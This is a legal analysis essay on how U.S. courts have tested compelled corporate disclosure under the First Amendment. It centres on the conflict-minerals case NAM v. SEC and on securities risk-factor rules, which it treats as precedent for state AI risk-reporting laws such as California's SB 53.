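# Securities disclosure litigation as precedent for AI risk reporting mandates

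## How courts test laws that make companies speak

A compelled disclosure is a legal duty to state or publish information that the speaker might otherwise withhold. American law contains thousands of these duties. Food makers must list ingredients, lenders must state interest rates, and since the 1930s companies that sell securities to the public have had to tell investors about their business. Since 2012, businesses have challenged several newer disclosure duties in court, arguing that they force companies to speak in violation of the First Amendment. Meanwhile, legislatures have imposed disclosure duties on AI developers. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) cites California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's similar RAISE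 Act. Both the older disputes and the newer statutes raise the question of when the state may make a firm describe its own risks.

How courts test these laws depends heavily on what the company has to produce. It may have to report a number, as when a power company publishes how many tons of carbon dioxide its plants emitted last year. It may have to repeat the government's words, as when a cigarette maker prints a warning that officials drafted. Or it may have to form a judgment and put its name to it, as when an AI developer states how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon. A risk self-assessment, meaning a company's legally required judgment about harms it may suffer or cause, mostly falls in the third category, although numbers and judgments are hard to separate in practice because many numbers rest on estimates and on a choice of method.

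### Why a duty to speak is a First Amendment matter

The First Amendment bars the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states from abridging freedom of speech. Since the 1940s the Supreme Court has applied it to laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. In *Barnette* (1943) the Court held that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. In *Tornillo* (1974) it held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply to criticism. An order to include particular words changes the content of the speaker's message, whether it appears in a newspaper or on a company's website.

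Companies can invoke this protection because the U.S. Supreme Court has based much of it on the interests of listeners. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that advertising is protected because it is useful to the people who read it. He also noted that utilities have full First Amendment protection when they comment directly on public issues. Corporations therefore generally have the same protection as other speakers, but they have less for commercial speech, which is speech tied to a commercial transaction, such as advertising. Powell reasoned that sellers know their own products and can check their claims about them, and that the profit motive makes regulation less likely to deter them from advertising.

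Powell's opinion defined commercial speech in two different ways. The first definition covers expression that relates solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience, and the second covers speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the first was too broad, since it could include an economist's dissertation on the money supply, and that the second might be too narrow. An ordinary advertisement satisfies both. A risk report on a company's website proposes no sale, and it is debatable whether it concerns only economic interests, so its status as commercial speech may depend on which definition a court uses.

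### The three tests

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test to pass and the starting point for any law that dictates content. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The law fails if the government could reach the same goal while burdening speech less, and few laws pass. A government can try to avoid speech tests by arguing that its law regulates conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, courts that accept this argument ask only whether the law is a rational way to address the problem, but the Supreme Court has seldom upheld a law against a First Amendment challenge on that ground.

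Intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson*. In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising promoting electricity use. In 1977, with the shortage over, the commission extended the ban to conserve energy, and one of the utilities sued. Justice Powell's opinion for the Supreme Court set out a four-step test. A court first asks whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading, because the First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that fails either condition. It then asks whether the government's interest is substantial, whether the rule directly advances that interest, and whether the rule is more extensive than necessary.

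The commission's ban passed the first three steps and failed the fourth. Nobody called the advertisements false. Energy conservation was a substantial interest, and the ban advanced it directly, since the utility would probably not have fought for advertising that did not raise its sales. The commission's other aim, fairer electricity rates, was also substantial, but Powell found the link between advertising and rates too speculative. The ban failed the fourth step because it also barred advertisements for heat pumps and other equipment that might save energy. Powell suggested compelled disclosure as an acceptable alternative, in which the commission would require advertisements to include information about the efficiency and cost of the service. The Court later made the third step stricter. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Central Hudson Gas and Electric Corp. v. Public Service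 Commission*, the 1995 decision in *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* requires the government to show that the harms are real and that its rule will materially reduce them.

The most lenient test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, advertised in Ohio newspapers to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him partly because the advertisement did not mention that clients who lost might still owe court costs. A lay reader would probably not know the difference between costs and fees.

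Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, threw out the discipline for the advertisement's drawing and legal advice but upheld the discipline for omitting a sentence about costs. Ohio wanted to forbid the drawing and the advice, but it wanted the advertisement to include the sentence about costs. White thought a seller's interest in withholding a fact about his own terms was "minimal", because the law protects advertising mainly for its value to consumers. A state may therefore require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. White did not require Ohio to survey readers, because the risk of deception was obvious. Ohio also did not have to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means.

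Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought White had exaggerated the difference between forbidding speech and requiring it. He argued that a disclosure rule should have to advance a substantial interest directly and go no further than reasonably necessary, which is essentially the *Central Hudson* test. The majority rejected his view in 1985, but Sokhansanj and Arnold report that some courts now begin with *Central Hudson* even for disclosures. If the law passes that test, these courts uphold it without reaching *Zauderer*.

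### One duty under each test

Suppose a state requires every seller of home batteries to post on its website how many of its batteries caught fire in the past year.

The state almost certainly wins under *Zauderer* review. The fire count is a fact about the seller's own product, posting it takes one line, and a buyer who sees no mention of fires may assume there were none.

Under *Central Hudson*, the outcome depends on the state's evidence, so the law is more likely to survive if the legislature studied the problem carefully before passing it. Fire safety is a substantial interest, but the state must show that publishing the counts would improve it, perhaps because buyers consult such figures or because sellers improve their batteries to keep the figures low. The state must also explain why the duty covers a shop that sold forty batteries as well as a manufacturer that sold a million.

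The law would probably fail strict scrutiny. Preventing house fires may well be a compelling interest, but the state could pursue it without making the seller post anything on its website, either by gathering and publishing the counts itself or by setting a safety standard for batteries.

The duty was the same each time, so litigants spend much of their effort arguing over whether the required statement is commercial speech and, if so, whether it is factual and uncontroversial enough for the lenient *Zauderer* test. Small changes in drafting can move a law from one test to another. If the state asked sellers to explain how dangerous their batteries are, instead of asking for the count, a seller could argue that it now had to publish an opinion, and the state could no longer safely assume that *Zauderer* applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts rather than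 judgments.

### How *NIFLA* narrowed the lenient test

For years many courts took *Zauderer* to cover most factual disclosures by businesses. That reading became harder to defend after the U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) in 2018. The case concerned a California law aimed at crisis pregnancy centers, which offer services to pregnant women and try to dissuade them from abortion. Licensed centers had to give clients a state-written notice that California offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, with a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to post a notice that they held no medical license.

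Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for five of the nine justices, held that both notices probably violated the First Amendment. He reasoned that *Zauderer* did not apply to the licensed centers' notice because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice would also have failed intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted to inform low-income women, but the law left out most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics, which serve millions of such patients, and the state could have run its own information campaign.

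Thomas did not decide whether *Zauderer* governed the unlicensed centers' notice, because he thought the notice failed even that test. California had to prove a real problem, and it had offered no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics. The state had also dictated the notice's exact text and required it in 48-point type at the entrance, regardless of what a center said about itself. In *Zauderer*, in 1985, White had accepted a risk of deception that seemed obvious, but after *NIFLA* a state defending a disclosure rule under that lenient test should bring evidence.

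The word "uncontroversial" remains hard to apply. Thomas objected to the subject of the licensed centers' notice and did not question its accuracy. *The Demise of Zauderer* (2019), a student note in the *Minnesota Law Review*, contrasts this with earlier decisions in which judges had asked only whether the information was true. Lower courts have since reached different results. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's required notice about cell-phone radiation because it did not force retailers to take sides in a heated political controversy. Later decisions rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. If scientific disagreement is enough to defeat a warning, almost any warning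 about an uncertain hazard is vulnerable, especially if the hazard is new. Defenders of disclosure laws can respond that Thomas said he did not question health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

### Content-based rules after *Chiles*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned a ban on speech, but its reasoning about content-based laws is also relevant to disclosure requirements. Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, sued, and eight justices agreed that the lower courts had not reviewed the law strictly enough. Justice Neil Gorsuch restated the general rule that laws regulating speech by its subject matter are presumptively unconstitutional and face strict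 scrutiny. Laws that favor one viewpoint are even more suspect, and Colorado's did so by allowing counselors to affirm a client's identity but not to help the client try to change it.

Gorsuch kept the exception for disclosure laws, writing that courts generally use a less searching review when a law requires speakers to disclose only factual, noncontroversial information in commercial speech. He counted such laws among those with a long historical tradition. This strengthens *Zauderer* where it already applies but makes it harder to extend, because Gorsuch refused to let Colorado combine several old traditions of regulation into a new category of less protected speech. A state that asked courts to treat corporate risk reporting as its own category would need persuasive historical evidence, as would anyone claiming a special exception for securities filings.

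Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but added that a content-based law which takes no side would raise "a different and more difficult question". She noted that the Court has often relaxed its review where there is no realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas. The battery-fire count would easily meet that condition, but a duty to discuss a harm in the legislature's chosen terms might not.

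### Whether *Zauderer* reaches beyond advertising

Zauderer had placed an advertisement, and White tied the test to preventing deception. Judges disagree about how far the test extends beyond those facts. Sokhansanj and Arnold distinguish three views. On the broadest, *Zauderer* covers factual commercial disclosures that serve many kinds of public interest. Courts have applied it to warnings about cigarettes and sugar and, in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), to country-of-origin labels on meat. Other judges treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, so disclosures outside the exception still get intermediate scrutiny. A minority would confine it to correcting misleading commercial speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter, and in *NIFLA* Thomas declined to decide what kind of state interest is sufficient.

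Some advocacy groups want to go further in the companies' favor. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) complains that *Zauderer* has given the government "a cut of commercial advertising for its own priorities". The Pacific Legal Foundation, a nonprofit law firm, relied on *Chiles* in a 2026 brief that urged the Supreme Court to reconsider *Central Hudson*. Its lawyers argued that the present rule is lopsided because it fully protects a customer's one-star review of a product but gives less protection to the seller's advertisement about its five-star ratings. The rule does treat the two differently, though Powell's point that sellers can verify claims about their own goods partly explains why. If the Court accepted the argument, the middle test would disappear, and a disclosure duty that did not qualify for review under *Zauderer* would face strict scrutiny.

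### Attacking the agency instead

A company can also defeat a disclosure rule without winning a free-speech argument. Federal agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sets disclosure rules for companies with publicly traded securities, have only the powers that Congress gave them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts must set aside an agency rule that exceeds those powers or is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the second ground means that the agency ignored important evidence, failed to answer serious objections or gave reasons that do not support its choice.

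Companies often argue both that an agency exceeded its statutory powers and that it violated the First Amendment. In *Central Hudson*, the utility made both arguments against the commission's ban. New York's highest court rejected the statutory argument, which rested on New York law, and the utility did not press it before the U.S. Supreme Court, so that Court decided only the First Amendment claim. If the utility had won on statutory powers, the ban would still have been struck down, but the case would not have produced the four-part test.

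The effect of striking down a disclosure rule depends on whether the court relies on administrative law or the First Amendment. An agency that loses because it reasoned badly can gather better evidence and try again, and one that lacked authority can ask the legislature for it. A ruling that the duty itself violates the First Amendment binds both the agency and the legislature. Courts usually avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, so they may strike down a disclosure rule without deciding whether it unconstitutionally compels speech. Such a decision is weak precedent for a state law on AI risk, because the federal Administrative Procedure Act does not govern state legislatures, and a developer cannot defeat a statute by showing that lawmakers explained it poorly.

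## The conflict-minerals label: NAM v. SEC

Manufacturers challenged the SEC's conflict-minerals rule under administrative law and as compelled speech under the First Amendment. They lost every administrative claim and won on the First Amendment only against one phrase that the rule made companies publish about their products. The main opinion is *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2015), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. The court had already ruled for the manufacturers in April 2014, but it reheard the case because its own law on disclosures changed three months later.

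### From the mine to the filing

Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) fund their operations partly by extorting money from small mines, and sometimes by running them. The mines produce gold and the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten, which end up in phones, cars and golf clubs. In 2010 Congress responded with section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a statute mostly about financial regulation, which required the SEC to make companies investigate and disclose where they get these four "conflict minerals". The theory was that public attention would lead companies to stop buying minerals that funded armed groups, and the groups would lose income.

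The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012 by three votes to two. The rule has three steps, illustrated here with a hypothetical listed company that makes garden pumps. Each pump contains a circuit board with about a gram of tin solder.

In the first step, the company determines whether the rule covers it. The rule applies because the company files reports with the SEC and its pumps will not run without the solder. Even a gram of solder is enough, because the SEC refused to exempt small quantities. The rule would still apply if the company hired a contractor to build the pumps.

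At step two, the company makes a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", in practice by asking its suppliers. The solder supplier replies that its smelter buys ore from several countries, including Rwanda, and that nobody can say which ore went into which batch. Rwanda is one of nine neighboring countries that the rule treats like the DRC. If the supplier had shown that the tin came from Malaysia or from scrap, the company could have filed a short form describing its inquiry and stopped there. Instead, it has reason to believe that its tin may have come from a covered country.

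Step three is due diligence, a fuller attempt to trace the tin back through each owner. The smelter will not name its mines, so the attempt fails. The company must then file a conflict minerals report with the SEC and post it on its website. The report must describe the tracing effort, include a private audit and state what the company knows about the tin's origin. It must also list the pumps as products that have "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

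Under the statute, a product is "DRC conflict free" if its minerals did not directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups in the covered countries. The pump maker has no evidence that its tin funded an armed group, but it cannot rule that out, so its pumps get the same label as those of a competitor that knowingly bought from a militia's mine. The SEC had tried to soften the label for companies that did not know. The statute refers to products that are "not DRC conflict free", and the agency added "been found to be" for accuracy. It also gave companies two years, or four for smaller ones, in which they could call products whose status they could not determine "DRC conflict undeterminable" and skip the audit.

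The SEC estimated that compliance would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. It did not quantify the benefits. It also acknowledged that the rule's aim, peace in the Congo, was quite different from the usual aim of its rules, which is to protect investors.

### The April 2014 decision

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a trade group, sued the SEC. A district court rejected all its claims, and NAM appealed. A panel of Judges A. Raymond Randolph, David Sentelle and Sri Srinivasan heard the appeal.

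All three judges agreed that the rule complied with administrative law. NAM wanted an exemption for small amounts, but manufacturers often use these minerals in tiny quantities, so the SEC could reasonably fear that an exemption would defeat the purpose. NAM also objected that the statute requires a report only if minerals "did originate" in covered countries, while the SEC required due diligence if they "may have". The judges responded that the statute does not specify when due diligence must begin, and that the SEC wanted companies to follow up warning signs. They also let the SEC cover companies that contract out their manufacturing. On several of these points they deferred to the agency's reading of an unclear statute, as courts then did. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an agency could not count on the same deference today.

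NAM's last administrative argument was that the SEC had never determined whether the rule would do any good. Randolph, writing for the court, rejected this argument because Congress had ordered the SEC to issue a disclosure rule, the benefits would arise in a distant and poorly documented war, and an agency need not "measure the immeasurable".

The panel split on the First Amendment. Earlier D.C. Circuit decisions had confined *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception, and nobody claimed that the label did that. Randolph therefore required the label to meet at least the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*. He found that it failed because the SEC had not shown that less restrictive methods would be less effective. NAM had suggested letting companies describe their products in their own words, or having the government use the companies' information to publish its own list of products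 tied to the war. The SEC replied that companies could already add an explanation to the label. Randolph thought that this reduced the First Amendment harm but did not eliminate it, since almost anyone the state compels to speak can add an explanation.

The suggestion of a government list rested on a weak assumption. Randolph assumed that companies could determine whether their products were conflict free, and that the SEC could therefore do so from the same information. Most companies could not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that about 97 percent of the companies that performed due diligence for their 2015 filings could not tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups. The Commerce Department, which had a separate duty to list the world's conflict-mineral processors, produced a list of all known smelters and refiners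 in September 2014 but admitted that it could not tell which ones handled minerals that financed the fighting.

Srinivasan did not join the First Amendment ruling. Ten days earlier, the full court had agreed to reconsider in another case whether *Zauderer* applied only to disclosures meant to prevent deception. He wanted to suspend the label requirement until that case was decided.

### Why a case about meat reopened the dispute

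The D.C. Circuit decided *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014) en banc, with the full court sitting instead of a three-judge panel. Congress required country-of-origin labels on meat. A 2013 rule made them more detailed, so a package might have to say that the animal was born in Canada and raised and slaughtered in the United States. Meat packers objected, partly because the rule stopped them from using a simple label for cuts from animals of mixed origin.

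Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the majority, upheld the labels under *Zauderer*. He conceded that Justice White had stated the test in terms of deception, but he concluded that White's reasoning about the seller's "minimal" interest did not depend on deception. The D.C. Circuit therefore overruled its earlier contrary decisions, and Williams named the April ruling for NAM among them. The SEC and Amnesty International, which had joined the case to defend the rule, asked the panel to reconsider its ruling, and in November 2014 it agreed.

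Two other parts of Williams's opinion became important in the rehearing. First, under *Central Hudson* the government normally has to prove that a rule works, but Williams thought this was hardly necessary when the goal is to tell consumers about a product, because a label that states a fact will obviously convey it. Second, he left the word "uncontroversial" largely undefined. The packers disliked the word "slaughtered", but they did not dispute the facts on the labels, and the rule let them write "harvested" instead.

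History also supported the meat labels, because Congress had required country-of-origin marks on various goods since 1890. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court in 2018, relied heavily on that history in a separate opinion agreeing with the result. He would have applied *Central Hudson*, and he denied that the government has a substantial interest in simply giving consumers information, pointing out that some customers might want to know the political affiliation of a business's owners. A novel disclosure duty has no such history, so he would probably be less likely to uphold it.

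### Advertising, or all commercial speech

After *American Meat Institute*, the panel could no longer rely on its original reason for not applying *Zauderer*. In August 2015 Randolph, joined by Sentelle, gave a new reason, which was that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and, since *American Meat Institute*, labels at the point of sale. A conflict minerals report is neither an advertisement nor a point-of-sale label, since a company files it once a year and posts it on a website.

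Randolph counted thirteen references to advertising in White's four pages on compelled disclosure. He also cited two later Supreme Court decisions. In *Hurley* (1995), about who could march in a Boston parade, the Court described *Zauderer* as a rule for commercial advertising and added that speakers may generally refuse to state facts as well as opinions. In *United Foods* (2001), about compulsory payments for mushroom advertising, the Court distinguished *Zauderer* as a case about lawyers' voluntary advertising. Randolph concluded that *Zauderer* did not apply and that the label failed *Central Hudson* for the reasons given in 2014. He left open whether the reports were commercial speech at all. If they were not, strict scrutiny would apply.

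Srinivasan, now dissenting, replied that White had mentioned advertising so often because the case was about an advertisement. White's reasoning rested on the value of commercial speech to consumers, which does not depend on where the words appear. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit itself had treated corrective statements on a tobacco company's website as commercial speech. The conflict minerals report was also meant for people deciding whether to buy a company's products or shares. Srinivasan knew of no other court that had made Randolph's distinction, and he thought it produced absurd results. The lenient test would have applied if the SEC had ordered the pump maker to print the phrase on every box, but the stricter test applied because the SEC required only a page on a website, which any company would prefer.

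Randolph blamed the anomaly on *American Meat Institute*, which had stretched *Zauderer*. That explains how the anomaly arose but does not justify it. A better defense of his line is that an advertiser has already chosen to speak about his product and the state only requires him to add missing information, whereas the pump maker had said nothing about the Congo until the law required it to. But the lenient test also applies to country-of-origin labels on steak, even though a packer may have said nothing about Canada before having to add the label.

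### Proof that the label would work

Randolph added an alternative ground in case he was wrong about advertising. Even under *Zauderer*, he wrote, the government had to show that the measure would achieve its aim. He accepted that relieving the humanitarian crisis in the DRC was a sufficient interest, but he considered the link between a phrase in a corporate report and less suffering in the eastern Congo pure speculation. Congress had held no hearings on the likely effects of section 1502 before passing it. Later testimony conflicted, and some reports suggested that the law had backfired, with American companies avoiding the region altogether, miners losing their livelihoods, and some miners joining the rebels. Randolph did not claim to know that the rule would fail, but the SEC bore the burden of proof and had already said that it could not quantify the benefits.

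Srinivasan disagreed about what the SEC had to prove. In his view, the law's immediate aim was to reduce the money that armed groups made from minerals, and it seemed to be working, because companies were buying less from the region. If lost mining jobs then pushed men into militias, that was a further consequence, which Congress could address by changing the law. He also thought courts should defer to predictions about foreign affairs and judge them by what legislators could reasonably believe when they acted. Otherwise, a statute's constitutionality could change from year to year as new reports arrived from the mines.

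This is the least convincing part of Randolph's opinion. He assumed that *Zauderer* applied and demanded proof that the disclosure would achieve its objective, yet his own footnote read *American Meat Institute* as holding that *Zauderer* does not require the government to prove this. The two positions are consistent only if *American Meat Institute* excuses the government from proof when its goal is to inform buyers, but not when information is a means to some distant end. Randolph never stated that distinction, though Williams's reasoning supports it, since a label obviously informs buyers but its effect on peace is uncertain.

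In 2014 the panel excused the SEC from measuring the rule's benefits, because administrative law requires only that an agency act reasonably with the information it has. In 2015 the lack of evidence for those benefits was one reason the panel rejected the label under the First Amendment. An agency or legislature that expects a compelled-speech challenge therefore cannot assume that a record good enough for administrative law will satisfy the First Amendment.

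### A metaphor or a defined term

Randolph's remaining objection was to the label's wording. *Zauderer* covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, and he thought the label was neither. "Products and minerals do not fight conflicts", he wrote in 2014, and he repeated the passage in 2015. He considered "not conflict free" a metaphor that assigned moral responsibility for a war. The rule made a company "confess blood on its hands" even if it condemned the war and denied that buying a gram of tin made it responsible.

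He was also skeptical of the test he was applying. If "uncontroversial" meant only "accurate", it would add nothing to "purely factual". But if it meant free of public dispute, the meat labels should have failed the test, because Canada and Mexico were challenging them at the World Trade Organization at the time. The distinction between fact and opinion is also unclear, since deleting the words "in my opinion" makes almost any opinion look like a fact. Accepted facts can change too. A court once upheld an order against egg producers who advertised that eggs do not raise cholesterol, but in 2015 a federal advisory committee found no appreciable link between cholesterol in food and in the blood.

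Srinivasan disagreed, reading the label as a statement of fact. "DRC conflict free" had a statutory definition, which a company either had or had not found its product to meet, and the rule put the term in quotation marks so that readers would notice. The statement would appear within a long account of smelters and suppliers, where few readers would take it as an admission of wrongdoing. Companies could also add whatever they liked, and the SEC had drafted sample language explaining that a company could not trace its minerals and that securities law therefore required it to use the phrase. Companies might find the label embarrassing, but restaurants dislike posting calorie counts, and courts have upheld that requirement. He took "uncontroversial" to mean that nobody could seriously dispute the accuracy of the facts, even if the subject was controversial.

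Randolph and Srinivasan agreed that a statutory definition does not necessarily turn a slogan into a fact. Randolph warned that otherwise the government could make companies call their own products environmentally unsustainable. Srinivasan wrote that a phrase an ordinary reader would take as opinion remains one even if a statute defines it by the quantity of some pollutant. They disagreed mainly about how an ordinary reader would understand "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", and neither side cited a survey of readers.

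The Supreme Court has since moved toward Randolph's reading of "uncontroversial". In *NIFLA*, Justice Thomas objected to a notice's subject, not its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with Srinivasan's definition of the word. The rest of Srinivasan's argument, that a defined term with room for explanation can state a plain fact, does not depend on that definition.

### What exactly fell

The holding is much narrower than the rhetoric. The D.C. Circuit held that the statute and the rule violate the First Amendment "to the extent" that they require companies to state that products have "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The holding covers that statement both in the report to the SEC and on the company's website. The district court had thought NAM was challenging only the website statement, but NAM's lawyer told the appeals court that it was also challenging the statement in the filing.

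The other requirements stayed in force: the origin inquiry, the due diligence, and the report, including its account of suppliers and smelters. The court did not decide whether these requirements satisfy the First Amendment, because NAM said it had no First Amendment objection to the rest of the report. The case therefore shows that a company might not have to publish a damning phrase, but it does not establish that the government can require the rest of such a report.

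It is unclear whether the ruling struck down any part of the statute. Srinivasan had pointed out in 2014 that the Act requires companies to list the relevant products but does not prescribe any wording, and that the mandatory phrase came from the SEC. The majority said that if this was right, its ruling left the statute intact, but the SEC did not help it settle the point. Because the holding is so limited, defenders of other disclosure rules can argue that it does not cover their rules, as the SEC later did for its climate rule. The holding binds only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., although judges elsewhere may find it persuasive.

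In November 2015 the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the government did not take it to the Supreme Court.

### Enforcement after the ruling

The SEC had suspended the label long before that. Its staff announced in April 2014, two weeks after the first decision, that companies did not have to use it, and the agency put that part of the rule on hold in early May. The first reports were not due until the end of that month, so no company ever had to use the label. The staff also dropped the audit requirement, except for companies that chose to call their products "DRC conflict free".

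In April 2017 the district court's final order set aside only the label and sent the matter back to the SEC. Four days later the agency's staff went well beyond the judgment, saying they would not recommend enforcement against companies that described their origin inquiry but left out due diligence, which had survived every challenge. According to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the staff's position does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still bring a case, but some companies have taken it to mean that nobody will penalize them. In June 2024 a review of the rule was on the agency's long-term agenda, with no action expected within a year. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* reports no notable regulatory change since 2017. Companies still have to carry out the origin inquiry and disclose it.

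Congress may go further than the staff did and repeal the disclosure requirements. U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 7085* (2026), a bill that would do so, reached the House calendar in March 2026. In June the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the president to consider ending the requirements, or at least to revise or waive them, and called them ineffective and harmful to American strategic interests.

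### What companies reported, and what happened in the Congo

Most companies still do more than the SEC's staff insist on. GAO counted 1,321 filings in 2014, a low of 1,005 in 2022 and 1,017 in 2023. From a random sample of 100 filings, it estimated that 94 percent of the companies that filed in 2023 performed due diligence, six years after the staff had said they could leave it out. Some industry representatives credited pressure from customers. The audit nearly disappeared, however, with only seven of the 1,017 filers submitting one. None of the 100 sampled companies called its products "DRC conflict free", so companies avoided the favorable label as well as the unfavorable one.

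The reports have become somewhat more informative. In 2023 an estimated 63 percent of companies reached a preliminary view on where their minerals came from, up from 49 percent in 2015. But 62 percent of those that went on to due diligence still could not determine the origin. Only 15 percent said they could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not. The pump maker's problem is therefore typical. Suppliers leave surveys unanswered or return one form for their entire catalog, smelters treat their sources as trade secrets, and smugglers attach genuine tags to ore from the wrong mines. If the label had taken effect, it would mostly have applied to companies that did not know whether their minerals had benefited armed groups.

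The results in the Congo are worse. GAO compared the territories of the eastern DRC that the law was most likely to affect with other territories nearby, using data on violent events from July 2004 to December 2022. After adjusting for mineral prices, earlier violence and other influences, it found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence. Violence instead spread in affected territories with small-scale gold mines. In the average such territory, the chance of at least one violent event in a given month rose by 43 to 95 percent compared with the years before the law. One likely reason is that gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals, so armed groups increasingly fought over it. GAO found no change in the number of violent events in the neighboring countries.

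Academic studies that GAO reviewed had similar results. The economist Jeffrey Bloem found in 2023 that the Dodd-Frank Act roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. He also found evidence that employment at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fell by 42 to 51 percent, and suggested that men without mining work had more reason to join armed groups. Randolph had given this in 2015 as one example of how the law might have backfired.

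GAO's estimates call for caution because they may mix the effects of American disclosure with those of a Congolese mining ban. GAO dated the rule's effect from July 2010, when Congress passed the law, because companies began to react before the SEC had written any rules. Two months later, the Congolese president banned mining in three eastern provinces for about half a year, and GAO counted the territories under that ban among those most affected. The SEC also disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results. Several armed groups have also grown or returned since 2017 for reasons that have little to do with tin. However, people in the industry told GAO that the rule had made companies examine their suppliers more closely. A 2020 study also found that households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined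 soldiers, although they did not feel any safer.

This evidence supports Randolph's doubt that disclosure would bring peace. GAO measured the effect of the law as a whole and of the inquiries and reports that the court left standing, but not the effect of the label, which was never in force while the data accumulated. If failure to reduce violence is a constitutional defect, the duties to inquire and report have it too, and the question stayed out of court only because NAM chose not to challenge them. Srinivasan would answer that Congress should repeal a law that has disappointed it, as the sponsors of HR 7085 want.

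### When the company writes its own sentence

If Congress replaced the label with a duty to describe the results of due diligence in the company's own words, the pump maker might write that it traced its tin to two smelters, one of which buys ore from Rwanda and would not identify the mines. Much of Randolph's reasoning would then no longer apply, because the company would not be using a metaphor or admitting guilt. This duty would also match the first of the two alternatives NAM had proposed. Randolph called both intuitive and faulted the SEC for not considering them properly.

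Other parts of Randolph's reasoning would still apply. The sentence would still appear in an annual report on a website, so on his view *Zauderer* would not cover it. The government would still have to show that publishing it does some good, and if it named peace in the Congo as the goal, it would face the same gap in the evidence. Randolph also quoted *Hurley* for the principle that speakers may decline to state facts. He rejected the idea that calling a rule a securities regulation earns it lenient review, and gave examples of unacceptable duties that this idea would allow. One was making companies disclose labor conditions in their foreign factories, which involves no government-written wording. NAM proposed "own words" as a better alternative to the label, but it did not concede that a law requiring them would be valid, and the court did not say so.

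The difficulty grows if the law requires a company to make a judgment. If the pump maker had to explain in its own words how far its products contribute to armed conflict, it could answer "not at all", so this duty would be milder than the label. But the question presupposes that buying tin might make a company partly responsible for a war. Randolph thought that a company could reject that idea by staying silent, which would be illegal under this duty.

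Srinivasan's dissent may give this duty only limited support. He defended the label because a statute fixed its meaning, so anyone could check whether it was true. An open question about a product's contribution to war has no such definition. Two honest companies with the same solder and smelter could give different answers, and neither could prove the other wrong. Srinivasan excluded matters of opinion from *Zauderer*, so under his test the government might lose the lenient standard because it had let companies choose their words. A legislature can reduce this risk by asking for facts the company can check, such as which smelters it uses, what it asked them and which ones refused to answer. The SEC's rule already requires much of this information, and NAM never objected to those requirements on First Amendment grounds.

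## Risk factors in securities filings and the claim of a securities exception

Federal securities rules require public companies to describe, in their own words, what could go wrong with their businesses. Courts have enforced these rules for decades without holding that they unconstitutionally compel speech. Defenders of newer disclosure laws often cite this record, but how much it helps them depends on why the securities rules have survived, and courts have never settled on one explanation.

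### What a company has to write

Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its securities a speculative or risky investment, and to explain how each one affects the company or the securities. Regulation S-K contains most of the SEC's instructions for the parts of a filing other than the financial statements. Risks that any company could list go at the end, under a separate heading. If the discussion runs past fifteen pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. The codified text in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors* also requires plain English. The risk factors section appears in a prospectus, the document a company gives investors when it sells new shares. Since 2005, most companies have also had to include the section in their annual reports.

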